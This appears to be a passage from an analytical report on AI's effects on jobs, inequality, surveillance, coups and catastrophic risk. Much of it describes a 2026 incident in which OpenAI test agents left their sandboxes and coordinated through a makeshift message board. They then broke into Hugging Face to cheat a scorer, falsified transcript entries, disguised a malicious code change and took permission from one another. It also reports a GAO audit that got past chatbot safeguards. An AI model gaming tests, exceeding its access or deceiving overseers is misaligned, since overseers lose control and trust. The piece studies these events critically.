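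Dismissal is worth avoiding because its effects last. Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs analysis of more than 15,000 Americans who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. The official survey doesn't record whether AI was the cause, so the bank scored each person by how exposed the occupation was to AI, how far the industry had adopted it, and whether the employer had abolished the post. It treated the top 30% as probably displaced by AI. Since 2025, these people have taken about a month longer than the others to find work and have been about 10 percentage points more likely to still be jobless a year later. The delay was about five weeks for people aged 35 or over and three weeks for younger people. The bank found no significant difference between the top 30% and the rest for the years before 2023.

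### Fewer young people in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses monthly records from ADP, an American payroll company. The main sample follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compares employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

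There were no widespread job losses in the sample. Employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Older workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap.

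The gap came from reduced hiring. Young people in exposed occupations were no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs. As in the example of the firm, this is to be expected while AI spreads slowly enough for employers to cut jobs by not replacing people who leave.

KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports Brynjolfsson's explanation that language models learn what people have written down, and new graduates also rely mostly on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers know things that nobody wrote down. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, and are absent where people mostly use it to help them do the task themselves. This pattern fits Brynjolfsson's explanation, and rival accounts have trouble explaining it.

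### Is it remote work?

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that researchers have blamed AI too soon. Working from home makes junior staff harder to supervise and slows their learning, which gives firms a reason besides AI to prefer experienced people. It also affects largely the same occupations as AI. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both AI exposure and remote work, electricians rank near the bottom for both, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77.

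A correlation that high can make AI appear to cause a decline that is due to remote work. Suppose each step up in remote work lowers the junior share of new hires by 5 points and AI has no effect. A study that looks only at AI exposure would still find a fall of roughly 0.77 × 5, or 3.9 points, for each step up in AI exposure.

Lambert and Schindler tested this with 243 million new hires, taken from online CVs, and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted that the junior share of hires would fall about 5 percentage points more by 2025 in occupations with well above average exposure than in those well below. When the calculation included both, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and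 regions that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later. That result matters because it doesn't rely on guesses about which jobs people could do from home.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was 17.9 points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap was still 15.2 points. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduced it much more, to 9.1 points. Adjusting for remote work, education and interest rates together left a difference of −8.0 points, with a 95% interval from about −19 to +3, so there may be no gap. However, if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

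The two teams also measured different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young employees at surviving American firms up to June 2026. Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires in four countries. Their data end in 2025, before many firms had used AI agents for long, and they do not rule out large effects of AI on jobs.

Other American evidence is just as divided. *You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. The paper uses government records, which avoids the worry that ADP's customers are unusual. But hiring fell immediately, when hardly any firm had reorganised its work around a chatbot, so AI is a doubtful explanation for the first part of the fall.

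Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the official household survey up to August 2026 to study unemployment. They concentrated on June, July and August, when many graduates enter the job market and their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not spike in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

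These findings are more compatible than they seem. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop is employed, so she adds to the payroll gap but not to the unemployment rate. The household survey also includes relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest effect.

Studies of individual firms tend to weaken the case that AI is reducing entry-level employment. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms in which those spending most on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% in the two years after adopting it. This doesn't show that AI creates entry-level jobs, because growing firms have more money for both software and staff. Social Europe's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* reports Humlum and Vestergaard's finding that firms that adopted chatbots did not drive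 the fall in early-career employment in Denmark.

AI probably explains part of the fall in junior hiring. Remote work and a weak market for new hires also explain part of it, but nobody has yet shown how much each factor contributes.

### What employers say they are doing

Newer studies have surveyed employers directly. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August and found that they expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means no effect, the average answer was 2.83 for experienced staff and significantly lower for beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would want additional experienced staff to supervise the AI, but the answers contradicted this.

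In an experiment within the survey, Rost and Stephany told some managers that they needed extra capacity for standardised entry-level tasks and told others that the tasks required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was 0.54 points less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, so the type of task seems to matter more than the worker's seniority. But firms with falling revenue were more likely to expect AI to cut their entry-level hiring (42%, compared with 29% of firms with steadier revenue), so some of what managers attribute to AI may be due to their firms' finances.

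Anthropic's economists interviewed staff at 58 American firms, which were all Anthropic customers and not a representative sample. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that only two had abolished a role and dismissed someone because of automation, while two thirds were hiring fewer people than they otherwise would have. Nine had cut outside contractors, and one financial firm had dropped well over a hundred, mostly data workers and developers abroad, who would not appear in the American payroll data.

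### Narrower gaps at work, wider gaps elsewhere

AI often reduces inequality among workers who have an AI assistant. Social Europe describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which an assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% overall and by about 30% among the less skilled and less experienced. Assisted agents two months into the job did as well as unassisted agents with over six months' experience. In an experiment with nearly 1,200 adults, access to AI removed about three quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated people on a business problem.

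AI doesn't always help people who are struggling. Otis and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Unlike a support agent, who can paste in a suggested answer, a shopkeeper has to judge which advice to follow.

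Even where AI helps novices most, firms may not want more of them. If each novice handles 30% more customer calls and the total number of calls stays the same, 77 novices can do the work of 100. Those 77 would be closer to their senior colleagues in productivity, but the other 23 would not have these jobs.

Firms may also be saving money now in ways that leave them with too few skilled workers later. *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S.* (2026), a RAND dissertation, describes hospital staff who translate medical records into billing codes. AI now does the simple cases that beginners used to learn from, and the remaining work needs more expertise. Each hospital would like somebody else to train the experts, so the loss of training is another externality.

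The evidence on wages conflicts. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found slower real wage growth in occupations where people use AI heavily, but no effect on employment. The effect on wages was worst in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and not significant for top earners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found that employment adjusted and base pay did not. It would also be surprising if chatbots hurt low-paid service workers most. These workers' wages rose unusually fast just after the pandemic, so a later slowdown may have little to do with AI.

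Gaps between countries may also widen. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) values the time that AI saves at $2.7 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP, but finds that in developing economies few people outside a small professional group use it. Countries such as India and the Philippines also risk having customers replace the services they export with AI, as the financial firm in Anthropic's interviews did.

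### Who keeps the savings

When AI replaces part of a wage bill, the money goes to whoever faces the least competition. For example, a firm has sales of 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to everything else, including profit. AI that costs 5 to run can replace 20 of the wages.

| | Workers | AI supplier | Owners and other costs | Saved by customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
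| Many AI suppliers, firm has no rivals | 40 | 5 | 55 | 0 |
| Many AI suppliers, firm has many rivals | 40 | 5 | 40 | 15 |
| One AI supplier, firm has many rivals | 40 | almost 20 | 40 | almost 0 |

The firm's workers lose 20 in every case. If there is competition at both levels, some of that 20 goes to customers, including those workers, through lower prices. If one company controls the AI, it can charge nearly as much as the wages the AI replaces. Social Europe compares such a company to a toll road, and because far fewer people own shares than earn wages, its charges would widen gaps in both income and wealth.

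The economics of frontier models do favour a small number of suppliers. A model costs an enormous amount to develop and comparatively little to run for one more customer, so the average cost is

F / Q + c

where F is the cost of development, Q is the number of units sold and c is the cost of running one. If F is $1 billion and customers buy a billion units, a single supplier recovers its development cost at $1 a unit, while ten equal suppliers each need $10. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. They also found that pay for research staff made up between 29% and 49% of the development cost of the models they examined. Money can't easily expand the supply of such people in a hurry. Data add to the advantage,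 since a company with hundreds of millions of users sees where its model fails them.

Using AI to do AI research could make a company's lead last longer. If a better model speeds up work on the next one, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests, the leading company pulls further ahead until something slows it down.

### Falling prices and open weights

So far, AI developers have competed fiercely on price. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the trained numbers that make up the model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without paying the developer. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. A developer can't charge monopoly prices for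 long if customers can run a nearly equivalent model for the cost of electricity and chips.

For ordinary uses, this is a strong argument against the toll road. An insurer that processes claims doesn't need the newest model, and last year's keeps getting cheaper. The argument is weaker in AI research, finance or hacking, where a few months would matter. The comparison also covers only models that developers have released, and a company could keep its best one for its own use. Even when a model's weights are open, running it at scale takes a data centre, so whoever owns the computers still decides who can do so.

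### Watching people without watchers

Dictators have always needed many people to help them. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 employees and perhaps twice as many informers, for a population of about 16 million. The police could easily record telephone calls, but they needed people to listen to the recordings.

Language models can monitor people's conversations. If each person speaks 16,000 words a day, that is about 21,000 *tokens*, the fragments of text that developers use to price their models. At 10 cents per million tokens, processing everything 16 million people said would cost about $34,000 a day, or $12 million a year. This excludes the cost of recording the speech, transcribing it and handling mistakes. A system that wrongly flagged 1% of the population would produce 160,000 suspects. A government would need people to sort through them if it cared whom it arrested,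 but not if it only wanted everybody to be careful about what they said.

There is evidence that surveillance of this kind works. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition systems after local unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protests. As with discrimination, the harm started well before the frontier models that the 2023 warnings were about, and with much narrower systems.

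Managers can use the same methods. According to Qubit, one department head in Anthropic's interviews starts each morning by checking how much each employee did in every hour of the previous day.

### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

The need for cooperation limits power more dramatically during a coup. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Soldiers, clerks, engineers and tax collectors can all refuse to cooperate, so anyone planning a coup has to persuade or frighten enough of them.

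Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently capable AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems built to obey him personally. A company executive could give models a secret loyalty, which they might pass on to the models they help to build, so that years later an army could be using systems loyal to that executive. A small group could also have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design, giving it the abilities of a huge expert staff without the risk of leaks.

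Davidson and his co-authors propose countermeasures for each danger. They say developers and governments should agree that AI must not help with coups and build that rule into the systems they deploy. They also say outsiders should test models for hidden loyalties, and several parties should share access to the strongest capabilities so that each can check the others.

The argument about cooperation is convincing, but the timing is not established. No one has carried out a coup like this, and it would take AI that can reliably replace whole departments, whereas employers still mostly use AI to avoid filling vacancies. Holding a country also takes physical force, so the army's robots would have to be good enough to replace its soldiers. The targets of a coup would have their own AI, and a close race between developers would help them. Secret loyalties worry leading developers and their imitators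 alike, because they would give no warning before someone used them.

Power could also become concentrated more slowly, without a coup. Governments listen to citizens partly because they rely on citizens' taxes and labour, and a strike is effective only if it stops work. If a few highly automated companies accounted for most production and tax revenue, voters might have much less bargaining power even if elections continued as before.

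### What would separate the forecasts

Acemoglu is also the best-known economist to expect modest effects from AI, and Fortune (2026) reports that he and Brynjolfsson have been arguing about this publicly for months. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade.

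The multiplication is hard to fault, so the dispute is over the inputs. If AI could profitably do 30% of tasks and halve their cost, the same calculation would give 15%. Acemoglu based his figures on studies of early language models and left out the possibility that AI speeds up science. Fan and Nguyen estimate that the time AI already saves is worth 3.4% of GDP, five times his figure for the decade. But saved time adds to output only if people use it to produce more, and one manager told Anthropic's interviewers that his staff used the ten hours they saved each week to walk their dogs.

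Employment figures alone will not be enough to judge AI's effect on workers for some time. Radio Radio's *Intelligenza artificiale, "Prima dei posti di lavoro a cadere saranno gli stipendi"* (2026) summarises an essay, published by Google DeepMind's institute, in which Imas, Koh and Legg predict that pay will fall before jobs do. If so, steady employment is weak evidence that AI is harmless. Esposito and Zhang, by contrast, argue that payroll statistics will exaggerate net job losses for years, because these statistics record lost jobs promptly but jobs at new firms late. They found no relation between AI exposure and job flows up to early 2026, but concede that this result is consistent with both their model and AI having no effect at all.

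Some observations would be more informative:

- If AI is behind the gap in young people's employment, the gap should keep growing as models improve, including in firms where everyone works in the office. If remote work is behind it, the gap should level off.
- Dismissals of experienced workers in exposed occupations, at firms whose sales are growing, would mean that AI had outrun turnover.
- A falling share of national income going to wages, together with rising profits at AI suppliers, would point to the toll road. Falling prices for customers would point away from it.
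- A widening gap between the best models that companies use internally and the best that anyone can download would make both market power and political power easier to concentrate.

Step 2 of the argument for early regulation is therefore only partly established for inequality. Junior hiring has slowed, but how much of the slowdown AI caused is uncertain, and governments can still respond with retraining, unemployment insurance and taxes as it unfolds. Surveillance is already doing damage. The case for early rules is strongest for concentrated political power, even though that risk has the least evidence, because the people who could reverse it would no longer be in charge.

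## How AI progress could lead to catastrophe

The catastrophes described in the warnings of 2023 would be far harder to survive than a dictatorship maintained with AI, though that would also do lasting damage. There are three main accounts of how AI could cause such a catastrophe. Somebody could deliberately use it to cause mass death. AI agents could pursue goals that nobody intended, and people could lose the ability to stop them. Or social harms and dependence on AI could build up until societies were too weak to recover.

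Each account describes a series of events, and the catastrophe happens only if all of them occur. Researchers can test the early steps, for instance by checking whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory, but they can't test the last ones without a disaster, so there is less evidence for the later steps.

### Deliberate misuse

Misuse leads to catastrophe only if someone wants mass death, gets real help from a model despite its safeguards, carries out the plan, and causes harm that spreads faster than anyone can contain it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted mass death, and in the 1990s it tried to attack Tokyo with biological weapons. It had money and trained scientists, but those attacks still failed, which suggests that a lack of skill has protected the public more than a lack of bad intentions.

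AI could weaken that protection by giving more people the skill. If n people are capable of an attack, and each has a chance q of attempting one and succeeding in a given year, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person capable of causing a catastrophe has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, a thousand such people create a yearly risk of about 10%, and ten thousand create a risk of 63%. These numbers are invented, but the risk grows with the number of capable people even if none of them becomes more dangerous.

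In the spring of 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned them to two scenarios, a bombing with mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. All four at some point triggered safeguards such as refusals or a suspended account. Investigators still got usable information from each in under 12 hours of testing (MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*). Experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect (FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*). The plans also contained mistakes, such as putting the roads in the wrong place (AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

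The audit is good evidence that determined users can get past the safeguards of leading products. It is much weaker evidence of how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities, because the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms. A bombing or a damaged substation, though terrible, would also be far less severe than a catastrophe for humanity.

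Pathogens are a greater concern because they spread by themselves. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to over a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection. On written tests, frontier models already outperform experts at planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. But such work also takes manual skill that nobody has fully written down, so a model that does well on these tests may not help a beginner much in the lab.

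*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial on this question. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses; one group could use language models and the other had only the internet. The main measure was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the internet-only group did. The difference was not significant. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and when the tasks were pooled, its success rate was about 1.4 times as high, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

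So few people finished in either group that the trial would most likely have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. It also tested models from mid-2025, and several newer generations have since replaced them. The result is a good reason to distrust test scores as a measure of danger, but it is weak evidence that current models are safe. Because the participants were novices, the trial also doesn't show what AI could do for a trained biologist, who already has the manual skill.

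The evidence that models can carry out cyberattacks is much stronger. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went further, finding previously unknown flaws in two companies' software and combining them with others to break into working systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) warns that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be similarly capable.

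It is doubtful whether cyberattacks could do enough harm to cause a catastrophe. Unlike deaths, damage to computers can be reversed, so an attack would have to disable many essential services at once, and keep them down for months, to threaten a whole society.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July break-in is more important as evidence about loss of control because no human attacker directed it. In 2023, fears about losing control of AI rested mostly on theory, such as Hinton's argument that gaining control would help a system achieve whatever goal it had.

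OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents ran in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI intended each to work alone and without the internet. But they found ways to reach the internet and to exchange messages through a shared server that supplied them with software.

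The trouble began with tasks that had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model. They divided up the work, and one agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Several ran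 experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others information.

The agents did all this to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had found the flag. METR thinks the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer, while OpenAI gives more weight to the possibility that they were looking for ready-made solutions. In either case the attack was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how flags were found.

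Before losing access on 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. Other agents later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI did not link the attack to its agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it. It could have acted much sooner, since one of its teams had noticed a message board and unauthorized internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

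### From cheating on a test to losing control

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". How much of a warning it is depends on the link in the chain.

| What loss of control would take | Evidence from the July incident |
|---|---|
| Agents act against their instructions | Strong. About 700 attacked a company that had nothing to do with their tasks. |
| They gain access that nobody gave them | Strong. They obtained passwords, servers and administrator rights at two companies. |
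| They work together to defeat oversight | Partial. They falsified records, but to fool an automated scorer. |
| They survive attempts to stop them | Weak. OpenAI was slow to notice, then shut the test runs down. |
| They gain enough power to do irreversible harm | None. |

The evidence in the third row is partial. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. These entries were small tests, and in the cases METR saw, the agents' stated purpose was to trick the scorer, never a person. But human investigators rely on the same transcripts, so the technique could mislead them too. At least one agent did try to deceive people, by giving a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description.

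Agents also accepted permission from one another instead of from a human. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then carried on after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Of the 533 agents already on the message board when the attack started, over 90% quickly joined in. That figure doesn't apply to AI agents in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and those that found the board were mostly stuck on impossible tasks and already looking for a way to cheat. Some agents that found the board refused to take part. One called the hacking "clearly unethical" and withdrew.

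For an episode like this to become a permanent loss of control, agents would have to keep running unnoticed, perhaps inside the AI company itself, where the computing power is. They could then interfere with the company's monitoring and with the training of newer models, while its staff handed more and more work over to AI. Eventually they would need control of weapons or infrastructure that people could not take back. The agents in July were far from this and often got in each other's way, but they had all that the early steps require, which is hacking ability and persistence.

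Some commentators think the danger came mostly from the people in charge. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to describing the agents as a civilisation or a conspiracy, because these words suggest sentience and distract from OpenAI's failures. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem (a failure to get AI to pursue what its developers intend), and wants accounts of it to read more like a plane crash report.

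OpenAI's own figures partly support them. The company ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in its public products. In later experiments, adding the public version's instructions and surrounding software made the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. If OpenAI's monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning, had been running on these tests, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

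Olson and Haldar are right that ordinary precautions would probably have prevented this attack, but that is only partly reassuring, because the 2023 warnings assumed that companies in a race would skip precautions. A hundredfold reduction would also have left about seven attackers out of 700 if each had acted separately, but in July one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds. Better safeguards also wouldn't explain why the model behaved like this without them. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the model had rewarded elaborate cheating, which became more common during the run.

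How far the behaviour could go remains unknown. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour. Three people could not read all the material, so they delegated most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry, tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months. METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards during incidents, so the behaviour was not peculiar to one model.

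### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed fears of AI taking over, for two main reasons. First, he argues that making language models bigger will not produce human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. Second, he argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In his view, some social animals evolved that wish, but engineers can build machines without it and give them objectives that include guardrails.

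The results of 2026 make LeCun's claim about human-level intelligence less reassuring, but they do not refute it, since hacking takes no understanding of the physical world. Agents built on language models worked on a project for days, divided up tasks and left notes that others could build on, which made up for some of what a single agent lacks. An AI system that is worse than a person at most things can still be dangerous if it is very good at breaking into computers.

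The July incident is consistent with LeCun's expectation that AI systems will not wish to dominate. The agents sought access to pass a test, and nothing in the reports suggests they wanted power for its own sake, but Hinton's argument does not depend on such a desire. The agents also had a simple guardrail, because their instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, and they put enormous effort into getting around it. LeCun could reply that an instruction is a poor substitute for an objective built into the system, but nobody has yet shown how to build in such an objective reliably for systems this capable.

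### When smaller harms add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe gradually, as harms that people usually classify as ethical or social accumulate until they cross a critical threshold. Manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption would wear down trust and institutions, and then a shock that a healthy society could have absorbed would cause the weakened society to collapse. Kasirzadeh argues that the philosopher Toby Ord overlooks this possibility when he describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event.

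A simple model shows how there could be a threshold at all. Let D be the damage a society is carrying, and suppose its institutions repair part of that damage every year. Damage also makes the institutions worse at repairing, so the amount they repair in a year is

D × (0.25 − 0.0025 × D)

Repair reaches its maximum, 6.25 units a year, when accumulated damage (D) is 50. If AI and everything else add 5 units of new damage a year to a healthy society, D rises to about 28 and stays there, because repair then equals new damage. If they add 7, new damage always exceeds repair, and D grows until the institutions stop working. An increase from 5 to 7 looks modest, and the society would seem to be coping for years.

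The model is invented, and nobody knows the real quantities or whether a real society has such a threshold. There is good evidence that AI adds to several kinds of harm, especially sexual imagery and fraud, but very little evidence that these harms reinforce each other or that societies have become worse at recovering from them. The elections of 2024 to 2026 are mild evidence of resilience, since voters coped with most of the fakes.

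*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a different slow route to catastrophe, in which institutions keep running but stop serving people. People would matter less to every institution that no longer needed their work, money or attention. Changes in one area would then make changes in others harder to correct. For example, a government funded by taxes on automated companies has less reason to protect its citizens from those companies. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without hostile AI or any one breakthrough, and that preventing it would take comprehensive regulation and international coordination.

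The first link, AI replacing some human work, may have begun in junior hiring. Oil states offer a partial precedent for the second. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable than those that rely on taxes, though political scientists dispute how much oil is to blame, and Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, remained one. There is no comparable evidence for the last link, that the loss of influence would be permanent everywhere. People who see it happening could vote, strike or pass laws while they still have the power, but they might not if each step is profitable for those who take it and looks too small to resist.

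*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while human society declines. This is a serious problem for Kasirzadeh's version. Frontier AI depends on chip factories, power stations, investors and peaceful trade. A collapsing society would have trouble maintaining these, so the damage might slow the AI progress that caused it. Kulveit's version is less vulnerable, because in it the factories and power stations still work well.

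### What experts' probabilities are worth

Several groups have asked experts how likely a catastrophe is. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest of these surveys, with responses from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those invited. It asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and others for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome.

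In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections, tried to persuade each other. A later study compared people already worried about AI with sceptics.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI advances | 5% |
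| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, from inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| "Concerned" group | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 25% |
| "Skeptics" | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.1% |

The 2023 survey's median probability of catastrophe through loss of control is higher than its median for AI catastrophe of any kind. These estimates are inconsistent, because the second category includes the first. The wording of a question seems to affect people's answers a great deal when they have little else to base them on.

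Estimates of the risk can also be expected to differ widely if catastrophe depends on a chain of events. Someone who gives each of five events an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, arrives at 33% for the whole chain. Someone who gives each event 50% arrives at 3%, and someone who gives each 20% arrives at 0.03%. The highest and lowest of these totals differ by a factor of about a thousand, though none requires an extreme view about any single event.

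Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. There are no past cases of extinction by AI from which to estimate the risk, as insurers do with car crashes. There is also no theory of how technology and politics develop comparable to the physics astronomers use to calculate the risk from asteroids, and astronomers can also draw on frequent small impacts. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and those who are good at predicting elections may not be good at predicting extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a guess is not enough to do so.

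They add that a track record would not expose a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If they forecast different sets of events, they would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule before the first was 95% likely to score better. If they forecast the same events, they would need roughly 100,000, which is still far more than anyone makes. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens, so it is safer to guess high. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to study it or to take up forecasting.

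This is a convincing case against using 5% or 0.38% in a cost-benefit calculation, but the same ignorance undermines any confident claim that the risk is small. The usual reply is therefore that governments can prepare for a risk they cannot dismiss without knowing its precise probability.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, makes this reply more precise. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence in favour, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. An estimate based on the sides you have seen would be 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, which a single probability does not show.

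Two experts who both put the chance of catastrophe at 25% can therefore mean different things. One may have strong evidence, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and three quarters against. The other may have almost no evidence either way, with a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997. Lohn recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe.

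However, a risk needs some positive evidence, not just plausibility, before it deserves scarce money and attention. Someone who knows nothing about aliens can't rule out an invasion, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments rightly don't spend much time on that. For AI, there is now evidence for the early steps by which misuse or loss of control could lead to catastrophe, and the July incident added more of it than any survey could. Officials can act on this evidence without deciding whether the chance of extinction is 3% or 0.03%, as long as the measure they're considering would be worthwhile even if the later steps never happened.

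## Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

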